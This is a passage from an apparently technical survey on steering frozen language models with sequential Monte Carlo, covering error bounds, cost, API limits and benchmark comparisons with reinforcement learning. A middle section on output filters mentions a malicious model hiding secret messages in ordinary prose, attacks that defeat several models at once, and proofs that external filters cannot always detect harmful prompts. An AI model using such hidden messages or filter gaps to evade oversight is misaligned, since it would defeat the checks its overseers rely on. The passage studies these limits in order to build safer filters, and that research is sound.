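Testing such bounds is difficult because the target usually can't be sampled directly. Golowich and colleagues avoid this problem by using one language model, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters), for both distributions. The base distribution is the model's output under one prompt, and the target is its output under another. The potential is the ratio of the two probabilities. Researchers can then sample the target directly and calculate the optimal twist, so they don't need SMC for this task, but they can measure its errors.

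In one experiment, both prompts asked for the same short story, so the base model already matched the target and only a bad twist could make the results worse. The researchers built 50 misleading twists. Each favoured a different style at first, such as a news article's, and became accurate by the last of 64 tokens. SMC with 32 particles made larger errors when the twist was further from the optimal one.

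A second experiment used optimal twists and 32-token texts but varied the target's style. The error was larger for targets further from the base model. A third experiment varied the number of particles from 2 to 128. SMC improved with more particles and came closer to the target than importance sampling and best-of-N at every particle count.

These results support the two conditions in the theorem as explanations of the error, but they don't validate its numerical bound. The researchers couldn't measure the total variation distance between distributions over whole texts, so they compared the average log-probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled texts under the two prompts. These averages can agree even if the distributions differ. They also replaced C_act and C_χ² with KL divergences, because the original quantities were too large or too noisy to estimate. The χ² values they observed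 were far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem gave no guarantee in the settings where SMC worked. On mathematics problems, a larger divergence often came with higher accuracy, whereas the theorem suggests that sampling error grows with divergence.

### Estimating Z and the distance to the target

SMC can also provide evidence of its accuracy. At each resampling, the program records the average factor by which the weights have changed since the last one. The product of these averages over the run estimates Z. Zhao and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is exactly Z, whatever the twist or the number of particles.

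In the a/b example with masking, Z is 0.089. With ten particles, a run with nine on *a* and one on *b* has an average weight of exactly Z. A run with no particles on *b* gives an estimate of 0.01, and a run with two gives 0.168. These errors cancel on average, but you can't tell from a single run whether its estimate is too low.

The average log estimate is a lower bound on log Z, because the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average. In the example, the bound is −2.98 and the true log Z is −2.42, which correspond to probabilities of 5.1% and 8.9%.

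An upper bound on log Z requires one exact sample from the target. The program places this text among the particles and keeps at least one copy through every resampling, while the other N − 1 particles run as usual. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average log estimate from such runs is at least log Z. In the example, this average is −2.05, or 12.9%. The exact sample is needed because a sampler that never finds *b* would otherwise leave *b* out of the estimate. If the program used one of SMC's own samples instead, the average could fall below log Z.

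The gap between the two bounds is at least KL(q‖σ) + KL(σ‖q), where q is the distribution of the text that SMC returns and σ is the target. A small gap therefore means that q is close to σ. In the example, the gap is 0.94 and the two divergences add up to 0.53. Using more particles narrows the gap, so a developer can add particles until it is small enough.

The same estimates make it possible to assess a fine-tuned model q, because

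KL(q‖σ) = (average of log[ q(x) / (p0(x)·φ(x)) ] under q) + log Z.

The average is easy to estimate by generating texts from the fine-tuned model and computing their probabilities under both models. Without Z, this estimate can rank two fine-tuned models, since log Z is the same for both, but it can't measure how far either is from the target. Estimating the other direction, KL(σ‖q), which reveals kinds of reply that the fine-tuned model is missing, also requires samples from the target. Zhao and colleagues used this procedure for the PPO and DPG results reported earlier.

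The main obstacle is getting an exact sample. Rejection sampling can provide one if the base model satisfies the constraint often enough. For infilling, a text sampled from the base model can be split into a context and a missing passage, and that passage is an exact sample given the context. Neither method may be feasible for a long reply under a strict constraint or a strong reward. The developer then has only the lower bound on log Z, which may look stable across runs because every run misses the same part of the target distribution.

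The estimate of Z has a further use that doesn't require an exact sample. One of the variants that Golowich and colleagues analyse runs SMC to the end, keeps the result with probability min(1, estimate of Z / M) for a chosen number M, and otherwise starts again. They use it to make the error fall exponentially when the twist is never wrong by more than a fixed factor. It also restores the guarantee about rare events. Because the estimate is unbiased, for a potential of at most 1,

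probability of E among the kept results ≤ p0(E) / (M · a),

where a is the share of runs that the program keeps. If M is 0.02 and it keeps half the runs, the hidden fault with a base rate of 10⁻⁶ has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the same as under the exact target. The developer can measure a directly and needs to know nothing about the quality of the twist. A poor twist makes the estimates erratic, which lowers a, so the program restarts more often and the bound weakens.

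### What can be certified about a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model is easier to verify than SMC because it can compute the probability of any given text. The probability that SMC produces a given text is a sum over every pool of particles that could have led to it, and there are far too many pools to sum over.

The exact target limits rare events more strictly than the KL penalty in fine-tuning does. If one in a hundred of the base model's texts satisfies the constraint, the target makes no event more than 100 times as probable as it was under the base model, and its KL divergence from that model is log 100, or about 4.6. A fine-tuned model with the same divergence could produce an event 38% of the time even if the base model produces it one time in a million. This is possible because the divergence is an average over texts, so a single event can account for all of it. Nothing suggests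 that training normally goes this wrong, but the penalty doesn't rule it out. Testing can set a limit only for prompts like those in the test.

Some methods obtain a certificate by adding a filter around the fine-tuned model. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, want to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject even under attack. They train a small guide model only on texts about that subject. The main model L answers the prompt, and the filter accepts an answer y of n tokens only if

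L(y | prompt) ≤ 2^(kn) · G(y),

where G(y) is the guide's probability of the answer and k is a chosen threshold. After T rejected answers the system declines to reply. For every possible prompt, the probability of returning y is then at most 2^(kn) · T · G(y). The guide never receives the prompt, so an attacker cannot influence that number.

Suppose the main model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on-topic and 0.01 if it is off-topic. With k = 2, the main model's probability may be at most 4 times the guide's per token. It is 2 times the guide's for the on-topic answer, which passes, and 10 times for the off-topic answer, which fails. With T = 1, no prompt can make the system return that off-topic answer with a probability above (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

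However, the certificate covers only one answer at a time, and there are too many unwanted answers to list. Emde and colleagues therefore certify a finite test set. Adding up the bounds for all unwanted ten-token answers gives about a million times the guide's total probability of producing any of them, and this factor grows exponentially with length.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that compares k models and doesn't require knowing which are safe. In each round, the algorithm picks one of the models at random and draws a text from it. It accepts the text with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

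The probability of drawing a text is its average probability over all k models, which cancels the denominator of the acceptance probability. Each round therefore returns a given text with a probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of those s models, for any definition of unsafe. With ten rounds and two safe models out of three, each with a risk of 10⁻⁶, the overall risk is at most 10⁻⁵ even if the third model is malicious. A text to which the three models give probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.01 has only a 4.4% chance of acceptance, because one model gives it a much higher probability than the other two.

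The method can catch faults that no inspection of the finished text would reveal, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary prose. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless models may overlap so little in their exact wording that the algorithm mostly abstains. The bound also applies to each prompt separately, and it gives no useful guarantee if all the models fail on the same prompt, as can happen when one attack works against many models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task.

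Both filters have to compute the probability of a finished text, so they suit fine-tuned models better than SMC samplers.

### When the potential is wrong

All the bounds on the distance to the target take the potential as given. In the earlier example, where a classifier scored harmful replies 0.05 and harmless ones 0.95, harmful replies had about 1.3% of the probability under the target distribution. Adding particles brings the sampler's rate of harmful replies closer to 1.3% rather than zero.

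Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found a similar pattern across a range of models and several types of filter. As they let the filters examine more candidate replies, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. That level is unreliable because they identified harm by keywords. They argue more broadly that reweighting makes harmful replies less probable without removing them. This is true of any finite reward, including the rewards used in fine-tuning. A potential of exactly zero does remove texts, but only those the checker recognises.

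Recognizing harmful text also has theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones for some language models, and that filtering outputs can be just as intractable. These results rule out a general proof that an external checker, such as the potential usually used in SMC, will catch every harmful reply. The models in the proofs are artificial, so the results don't show that filters fail on ordinary models.

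## Compute, latency and access to the model

More particles bring the output closer to the target distribution, but the model has to generate all of them, even though the user sees only one. Generating N particles of T tokens each takes N·T evaluations, where one evaluation computes the next-token probabilities for one text. Ordinary decoding generates a single text, so it takes T evaluations. With 16 particles, a 500-token reply takes 8,000 evaluations instead of 500.

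Scoring adds to the work of generating the text. A grammar check adds little, but a reward model as large as the base model roughly doubles the work, even if it stores its intermediate results between blocks. If it rereads each text from the start after every block, the work grows much faster as the text gets longer. For a text of 2,048 tokens in blocks of 64, the scorer then processes 16.5 times as many tokens as the text contains.

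Rollouts can add more than either. If each trial continuation is one block long, a single repair move in the sampler of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues requires the model to generate five blocks to decide on one.

### Why the delay grows less than the computation

A graphics processor (GPU) has to read all the model's weights from memory to generate one token. For seven billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 14 GB. The arithmetic takes much less time than the reading, so most of the processor is idle. If the GPU extends 64 particles together, it reads the weights only once for all 64.

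Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, express this in a formula. The delay is proportional to

T · N / s(N),

where s(N) is the number of tokens per second that the hardware produces with N texts at once, divided by the number it produces with one. If s(N) equals N, the additional particles take no additional time.

The spare capacity is limited, though. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa et al., 2026) gives a worked example with a limit of 295 tokens per pass. Four requests with 64 particles each use 256 tokens, which is within the limit. A fifth request raises the total to 320, and from then on the delay grows in proportion to the number of particles. The calculation leaves out the time needed to read each particle's stored data. That time increases with the length of the text, so with long texts the slowdown starts before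 the limit is reached.

A busy server has little spare capacity because it already combines requests from many users in each pass. On such a server, 64 particles for one user take the place of 63 other users' texts, so the capacity used approaches 64 times that of ordinary decoding.

### Copying a particle's state

A transformer stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, so it doesn't have to recompute them each time it adds a token. When resampling copies a particle, the copy needs this key-value (KV) cache as well as the text.

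Azizi and colleagues copy the caches during resampling because rebuilding them from the text would waste computation. About 14 of their 64 particles survive a typical resampling, and duplicates of these fill the rest of the new pool. The sampler stores one physical cache for each survivor and its duplicates until they draw different tokens. This lowers the brief peak in memory during resampling from 128 caches to about 78.

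Specialised serving engines reduce the work of copying further. As *KVGuard* (2026) describes, vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM divide the cache into blocks and count how many texts use each block. Emara and colleagues built their sampler on SGLang, so resampling only copies a list of block addresses and raises the counts. Particles that begin with the same text keep sharing the blocks for that text after they diverge. This sharing reduced cache memory by 72.3% with eight particles.

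### Measured delay and memory

Azizi and colleagues timed a sampler whose target is proportional to p0(x)⁴, so the potential is p0(x)³, which favours texts that already have a high probability. This potential needs no reward model, so the timings cover only the sampler.

SMC was compared with Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which applies the moves described earlier many times to a single text, each time rewriting everything after some position. SMC used 64 particles and had similar or higher accuracy on most tests. The table gives the delay on MATH500 relative to ordinary decoding with the same model.

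| Model | Metropolis-Hastings | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.30 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.20 | 1.46 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16.12 | 3.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.34 | 1.55 |

If the texts were equally long, the runtime ratio of 1.61 would mean that the GPU produced about 40 times as many tokens per second with 64 particles as with one, but the lengths probably differed. On graduate-level science questions, the same model took 0.76 times as long with SMC as without it. Generating 64 texts in a batch cannot be faster than generating one of the same length, so the sampler must have favoured shorter answers there.

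Metropolis-Hastings is slow mainly because each move has to wait for the previous one. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which introduced the method for this target, calculates that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, far fewer than the 64 times for SMC. It could therefore be cheaper to run on a busy server, where total computation matters more than waiting time. However, the number depends on the settings, and Azizi and colleagues estimate about 83 times for theirs at the maximum length of 2,048 tokens. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, report speed-ups of up to 12.6 times from concentrating the moves where the model's next token is most uncertain.

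The slowest replies often matter more to users than the average. In *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Yu and colleagues report the time within which 95% of MATH500 problems finish. With the same large budget for both methods, it was 1,318 seconds for Metropolis-Hastings and 73.7 seconds for their version of SMC.

With 64 copies of the text, Qwen2.5-7B used an average peak of 18.38 GB of memory across prompts. This is only 2.9 GB more than for a single text, and it fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. However, most answers were well below the limit of 3,072 tokens. The cache takes about 57 kilobytes per token, so 64 separate texts of the full length would need about 11 GB of cache, and the total would no longer fit on that card.

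Azizi and colleagues ran all these tests with Hugging Face's general-purpose software rather than a specialised serving engine. Such an engine would speed up SMC, but it would also let ordinary decoding use the idle capacity to serve other users. The ratios in the table therefore apply better to a lightly loaded machine, such as a researcher's own GPU, than to a commercial service.

### When training becomes cheaper

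Let F be the one-off cost of fine-tuning, c the cost of an ordinary query and k the factor by which sampling multiplies it. Training pays for itself after

F / ((k − 1) · c) queries.

Suppose fine-tuning costs $10,000, an ordinary query costs $0.001, and sequential Monte Carlo makes each query 16 times as expensive. Sampling then adds $0.015 per query, so fine-tuning becomes cheaper overall after about 667,000 queries. A popular service can reach that number within a day, while an internal tool may never reach it.

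The break-even point depends strongly on k, which need not equal the number of particles. On an otherwise idle GPU with a delay ratio of 1.61, k is also about 1.61, and the break-even point moves to about 16 million queries. Running a reward model or verifier alongside the sampler raises k. If the sampler needs a trained twist, its training cost has to be subtracted from F. Cheaper hardware lowers both F and c, so its effects on the break-even point partly offset each other.

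The formula also assumes that the developer trains only once. If the requirements change every month and the system answers 100,000 queries a month, sampling adds $1,500 a month, while retraining costs $10,000.

According to *Reasoning with Sampling*, answering a set of problems with its sampler generates about as many tokens as one pass of GRPO training over equally many problems, with eight attempts at each. A typical training pass generates more tokens because it uses 16 attempts and a larger set of problems, but the developer uses that compute only once.

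### Ways to reduce the cost

A fixed number of particles wastes computation on easy prompts. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) illustrates this for best-of-N with two prompts, one on which 95% of replies succeed and one on which 5% do. With 25 replies for each, the expected number of prompts solved is 1.72. This rises to 1.87 if each prompt first gets ten replies and the remaining 30 are used on whichever prompt is still unsolved.

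Their method does the same with graded rewards. It estimates each prompt's reward distribution from a few replies, then repeatedly assigns the next reply to the prompt whose best reward it is expected to raise most. Across 12 pairs of language model and reward model, it was competitive with uniform budgets 20% larger. Two rounds are enough, so the replies within each round can still be generated in parallel. In SMC, Wang and colleagues adapt the number of particles to the difficulty of the problem. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues suggest adapting the number of rollouts, giving more to particles whose prospects are unclear.

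#### Drafting with a smaller model

Speculative decoding speeds up ordinary generation with a small draft model. The draft model writes K tokens, and the large model computes their probabilities in a single pass. The program accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is its probability under the large model and q(x) its probability under the draft model. At the first rejection, the program draws a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, but a poor draft wastes most of the computation.

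Emara and colleagues replace this test with SMC. The draft model extends N particles by K tokens each, and the large model scores them all in one pass and adds one more token to each. The ratio p/q becomes the importance weight, and resampling drops the particles with bad drafts. Every round therefore adds K + 1 tokens. While the GPU has spare capacity, the speed-up over ordinary decoding is

(K + 1) / (ρK + 1),

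where ρ is the size of the draft model divided by that of the large one. For models with one and eight billion parameters and drafts of 16 tokens, this is 17/3, or about 5.7. Eight particles take up 136 places in the large model's pass, so with the limit of 295, two users fit and a third begins to slow everyone down.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four GPUs, the system produced 342 tokens per second, 5.2 times the speed of ordinary decoding and 2.36 times that of well-optimised speculative decoding. Its accuracy stayed within 3% of the large model's. Developers can trade accuracy for more speed. On grade-school arithmetic with an eight-billion-parameter model, one setting reached 81% accuracy at 290 tokens per second and another reached 72% at 380. Ordinary speculative decoding reached 78% at 250.

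The drawback of Emara and colleagues' method is that its output is approximate. They bound the error of a single round but not how errors build up over many. In their main experiments, they also use the method only to imitate the large model, not to steer it. The weights can in principle include a potential for a constraint or a reward, but Emara and colleagues leave this to future work, apart from a test that sharpened the model's own distribution.

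In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) steer a frozen large model towards a reward by fine-tuning only the draft model, using DPO on human preferences. The chance that a drafted token is accepted depends on its probability under the large model and under the draft model as it was before DPO, so the acceptance test doesn't remove the preferences the draft model learned. With Llama-3-8B, a reply took 10.7 seconds, compared with 58.0 for best-of-10 and 6.5 for ordinary decoding. The average reward was 6.14, compared with 6.37 for best-of-10 and 5.63 for ordinary decoding.

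The saving is probably smaller than that comparison implies. Best-of-10 took nearly nine times as long as a single reply, which suggests that the ten replies were generated one after another. Batching them would have shortened the wait. The method's proof also assumes that the small model has learned the reward exactly, which Li and colleagues say is hard to verify.

#### Training on the sampler's output

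A developer can also fine-tune the model to imitate texts collected from the sampler. Later queries then need only the usual amount of compute. Raman and colleagues note that developers already use best-of-N replies as training data this way, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues propose using samples from their method as data for reinforcement learning.

At the prices in the example, 10,000 texts from the sampler cost $160. If the whole procedure cost $1,000, it would pay for itself after about 67,000 queries. But the model's weights are no longer frozen. The new model generates a single text with no importance weights to correct it, so its errors remain in the output. Running SMC on the new model, as Kim and colleagues did, could correct them, but that brings back the cost of sampling.

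### What the sampler needs from the model

The full method requires the next-token probabilities, the ability to continue from any partial text, and a state that the program can copy. If the base model is the proposal and the potential depends only on the text, the program doesn't need the probabilities, because they cancel in the importance weights. It could then request one block at a time from a remote model, score the blocks and resample. Token masking and most learned twists need the probabilities, usually for the whole vocabulary.

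Copying the state is optional, but it saves a lot of work because the program would otherwise have to resend each partial text for every block. For 16 particles of 2,048 tokens in blocks of 64, the model would read about 508,000 tokens to write 33,000, not counting the prompt. The method does require the ability to continue a partial text, since without it the program can only draw complete replies and choose among them, as in best-of-N.

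Downloadable models meet all three requirements. The SMC experiments described so far steered models such as Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can run on their own hardware. Open-source inference engines give the program control of the cache.

Commercial interfaces offer much less:

- **OpenAI.** In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, although GPT-5.1 returned some. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-5.6 added explicit controls for caching prompts. These save repeated reading but do not hand the program a state to copy.
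- **Google.** A forum user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash did. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message to the same effect.
- **Anthropic.** The API reference from Anthropic describes prefill, which lets a request supply the beginning of the model's reply. Some models reject it, and LiteLLM, a service that connects programs to many providers, lists Claude Fable 5.1 among them.

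Hidden reasoning is a further obstacle because it is part of a particle's state. Anthropic says that Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, and according to its *migration guide*, the interface rejects blocks that a program has edited, reordered or partly removed. A sampler therefore cannot stop the reasoning halfway and continue it in several ways. It could still send the same unaltered conversation several times and resample between complete turns, but a turn may be thousands of tokens long.

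These rules change often and may differ for newer models, so a developer has to test the specific model. They apply only to outside developers, since a provider can run SMC on its own models. *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (2025) proposes letting users send the provider a program that manages the cache. A user could then run a particle filter next to the model without receiving the weights.

### Actions that cannot be undone

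Resampling requires the program to copy or discard a particle completely. For plain text, the particle consists of the tokens, the cache and the importance weight. An agent (a language model that uses tools) also changes things outside the model. If it edits files in an isolated virtual machine, resampling still works because the program can copy the whole machine along with the particle, though this takes more storage and time.

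Resampling cannot undo a sent email. If eight particles each email a customer, the customer receives eight messages, and dropping seven of the particles does not recall theirs. The program also cannot properly copy the surviving particle, because there is only one customer, whose answer will depend on all eight messages. Payments and deletions without a backup raise the same problem.

The sampler therefore has to choose before the agent acts. It can draft eight emails, score them, pick one at random according to the weights, and send only that one. It then starts eight new particles, all containing the sent email. If the next reply shows that the email was a mistake, no particle remains in which the agent asked for more information first.

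SMC depends on later evidence to correct early choices, so an irreversible action such as sending an email is a bigger problem for it than for a fine-tuned agent, which can't recall the email either. Once the email is sent, SMC can no longer correct the choices that came before it. The score must therefore be based on consequences predicted from the draft alone. Simulating the customer could help, but errors in the simulation would then affect which email is sent.

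## Results on tasks whose answers can be checked

Researchers can check a database query by the rows it returns and a competition problem by its one correct answer, without asking people or a language model to judge the output. On tasks like these, they have compared SMC with simpler ways of enforcing a constraint and, in mathematics, science and programming, with reinforcement learning.

### Code, queries and molecules

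Loula and colleagues tested their sampler on the four tasks described earlier: stating an agent's goal, writing Python programs, writing queries, and designing molecules. They used Llama 3 70B for Python, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for queries, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for goals and molecules. A goal had to match the correct one, a Python program had to pass the benchmark's tests, and a query had to return the same result as a reference query. Molecules have no correct answer, so the researchers gave each one a standard drug-likeness score between 0 and 1.

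The table compares different combinations of the sampler's components. The mask enforces the grammar, the weights correct the distortion the mask causes, and the slower check is specific to each task, such as running the code. The methods with several particles used ten, and their score is an average over the particles, weighted by each one's share.

| Components | Agent's goal | Python | Database queries | Molecules |
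|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 6.3% | 21.3% | 53.1% | 0.13 |
| Mask | 8.6% | – | 55.9% | 0.19 |
| Mask, weights | 8.3% | – | 59.7% | 0.23 |
| Mask, weights, resampling | 40.1% | – | 59.6% | 0.21 |
| Mask, expensive check at the end | 28.9% | – | 58.1% | 0.39 |
| Mask, weights, expensive check at the end | 25.7% | 34.6% | 61.8% | 0.40 |
| All components (SMC) | 41.9% | 40.7% | 62.0% | 0.58 |

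The Python column has gaps because that task used no mask. Drawing ten complete programs and discarding those that crashed gave 34.6% accuracy. SMC raised this to 40.7% by dropping the crashing programs early.

Resampling helped most on the task about the agent's goal, where it raised accuracy from 8.3% to 40.1% even without the compute-heavy check. Adding the check then changed little. The weights from the mask alone probably carried enough information, because a particle loses weight whenever the model assigns probability to text that the grammar forbids. For molecules, resampling on those weights alone gained nothing, so they evidently carried too little information. Resampling with the validity check raised the score from 0.40 to 0.58, and the resulting molecules were also more diverse.

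Database queries improved by only nine points, and resampling contributed almost none of that. The base model already answered more than half of the questions correctly, and many of the remaining errors were probably ones that neither check can detect, such as counting the wrong thing.

Resampling also saved particles on the agent's goal, where five with it did better than ten without it, and ten did better than fifty.

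Some of the checks require information that a user might not have. The check on the agent's goal simulates a known correct plan, which this benchmark supplies. The Python check runs the program on the same test case that later determines the score, although it detects only crashes, not wrong results.

### Better samples and better answers

If SMC works by approximating the target distribution, methods that come closer to the target should also give better answers. Loula and colleagues tested this by running each method 100 times on one problem of typical difficulty from each task. Leaving out the weights moved the output further from the target on all four problems. Resampling brought it closer on the Python and goal problems but made no significant difference on the other two.

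Accuracy followed much the same pattern, except on molecules, where resampling raised the score considerably without a measurable gain in closeness. Four problems are also too few to establish a general rule.

In a second test, more useful in practice, the researchers grouped equivalent outputs, such as two differently written queries with the same meaning, and added up the shares of the particles in each group. For SMC, the correlation between a group's total share and its score was 0.79 on the agent's goal, 0.83 on molecules and 0.81 on database queries, but only 0.37 on Python. A high share is therefore a reasonable sign of a correct query. It is a much weaker sign for a Python program, since many programs can run without crashing and still compute the wrong thing.

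### Comparisons with larger and fine-tuned models

On three of the four tasks, a small model with SMC outperformed a model more than eight times as large that did not use SMC. On Python, the 70-billion-parameter Llama with SMC also outperformed Codex-002, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model fine-tuned for code.

Loula and colleagues correctly describe this as beating a fine-tuned model, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning because Codex-002 is an older model with different training data, and its score comes from a 2023 benchmark paper. Isolating that effect would require training the same Llama model on data-science code and comparing it with the steered original. At most, these results show that a good checker can make up for a large difference in size on tasks where the small model makes many detectable errors.

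### The power distribution

In mathematics, no grammar can tell whether half a solution will lead to the right answer. One can still use the base model's own probabilities as the score. The power distribution is

p_α(x) = p0(x)^α / Σ p0(y)^α,

where the sum runs over all texts y and α is greater than 1. In the notation used so far, the potential is p0(x)^(α−1), so the reward is log p0(x) and β is α − 1. The experiments below use α = 4, as the timing tests did.

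Suppose the correct solution to a problem has a probability of 0.3, and ten wrong solutions have 0.07 each. The base model is right 30% of the time. With α = 4, the correct solution has a weight of 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, and the wrong ones have a total weight of 10 × 0.07⁴ = 0.00024, so the power distribution is right 97% of the time.

The motivation comes from the distribution sharpening view of reinforcement learning, which holds that training mostly concentrates probability on solutions that are already likely under the base model. If this is right, a sampler should be able to produce the same effect with the frozen model. *Reasoning with Sampling* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning and found some support for this view. The trained model's solutions lay almost entirely in the region to which the original model assigned the highest likelihood.

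#### Why a low temperature is different

At a temperature of 1/α, a language model's sampler raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales the results before drawing the token. The power distribution also uses the power α, but applies it to the probability of the whole text and rescales only once.

A small example shows how the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 0.4 or *b* with probability 0.6, and that *a* has one possible continuation while *b* has three equally likely ones. The text with *a* then has probability 0.4, and each of the three texts with *b* has probability 0.2. With α = 4, the power distribution gives the *a* text a probability of 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴), or about 84%. Low-temperature sampling weights the first token by 0.4⁴ for *a* and 0.6⁴ for *b*, so it selects *a* only 16.5% of the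 time. It favours *b* because *b* has more continuations, although each is less likely.

Power-SMC, the sampler that Azizi and colleagues developed, draws tokens at the low temperature and corrects the result with importance weights. The factor for each step is

Σ p0(v | x_<t)^α,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the example, the factor at the second token is 1 after *a* and 3 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/27 after *b*. Dividing the 83.5% of particles with *b* by 27 leaves about 3.1, compared with 16.5 for *a*, so *a* gets its 84% back.

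This factor depends only on the text so far, not on the token the sampler draws next. Azizi and colleagues prove that sampling at temperature 1/α is the only proposal without look-ahead that has this property, and that it therefore gives the steadiest weights. The weights still differ between particles because a particle loses weight whenever the model's probability is spread over several possible next tokens.

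If the full power applies from the first token, resampling can fill the pool with copies of a few particles whose first tokens had high probability. Power-SMC therefore raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens and corrects the weights to keep the final target the same. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 particles, the gradual increase raised accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Without resampling, accuracy was 72.6%.

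In the mathematics experiments of *Reasoning with Sampling*, the sampler's solutions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary decoding and 671 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Sharpening therefore did not simply select short texts here, even though every extra token lowers a text's probability.

### Power sampling and reinforcement learning

For the comparison, *Reasoning with Sampling* trained three models with GRPO on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset's training set. GRPO generates several solutions to each problem, checks their answers, and raises the probability of solutions that score above the group's average. MATH500 comes from MATH's test set.

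With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper's Metropolis-Hastings sampler solved 74.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 49.6% for ordinary decoding and 78.5% for GRPO. The sampler closed most of the gap between ordinary decoding and GRPO while keeping the model frozen and using no reward, checker or training data.

Azizi and colleagues then compared Power-SMC, which is much faster than Metropolis-Hastings, with the same GRPO-trained models. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved with a single answer. GPQA has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems.

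| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 49.8 | 21.7 | 64.0 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 29.3 | 72.0 |
| Best-of-64, ranked by the model's own probability | 67.0 | 30.3 | 65.9 |
| Power-SMC, 64 particles | 71.5 | 33.3 | 78.1 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 35.4 | 56.1 |

On MATH500, Power-SMC achieved about 90% of GRPO's improvement over ordinary decoding at full temperature. But well over half of Power-SMC's improvement came from lowering the temperature, which works with a single generated text and no particles. The particles added another 8.7 points. Comparing Power-SMC with full-temperature decoding therefore overstates the sampler's benefit.

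GRPO's remaining lead is small compared with the uncertainty. The standard error of one score is about 2 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems, and about 3.3 points on GPQA, which has 198 questions. GRPO also led with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 78.0 to 76.1 on MATH500 and by 36.3 to 33.3 on GPQA. I think these results show at most that training gives a slight advantage on the kind of problem the model trained on.

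The GPQA scores also partly measure formatting. Ordinary decoding scored 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because Azizi and colleagues counted every reply without a clear letter as wrong. Some of the gain from sampling may come from more replies stating a clear letter.

### Why the programming result is less clear

Power-SMC's 22-point lead on HumanEval is by far the largest in the table and the least reliable, because the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. Their scores show how well that training carried over to programming. A fairer comparison would use a model trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems.

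The papers also report different scores for the same method. For ordinary decoding with Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, Azizi and colleagues report 64.0%, whereas *Reasoning with Sampling* reports 32.9%. For the Metropolis-Hastings sampler, they report 76.2% and 62.2% respectively. Yet both papers give 56.1% for GRPO. Differences in the prompt, or in how the program extracts code from the reply, could produce gaps of this size. If the GRPO score in Azizi and colleagues' table comes from the set-up in *Reasoning with Sampling*, it isn't comparable with the other scores in that table.

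This changes the conclusion about training as well as the size of the lead. Training on mathematics made the model worse at programming when compared with a baseline of 64.0%, but much better when compared with one of 32.9%. In the set-up of *Reasoning with Sampling*, power sampling beat GRPO by about 6 points, which is probably the fairer estimate of the lead.

That paper's most striking result is for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, which scored 73.2% on HumanEval with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO training. In one of the failures, the GRPO model was asked to keep only the strings that start with a given prefix, and it wrote code that looked for the prefix twice in a row. But this comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the GRPO run barely improved the model even on mathematics, the subject it was trained on. Its MATH500 score rose only from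 40.0% to 40.6%.

Sampling also improved accuracy less on models with more post-training. On MATH500, Power-SMC raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 21.7 points, the instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini by 11.4, and Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained for reasoning, by 4.2. Qwen3-4B had less room to improve because it started from 73.6%, but the pattern is also what one would expect if post-training had already partly sharpened the models' output distributions.

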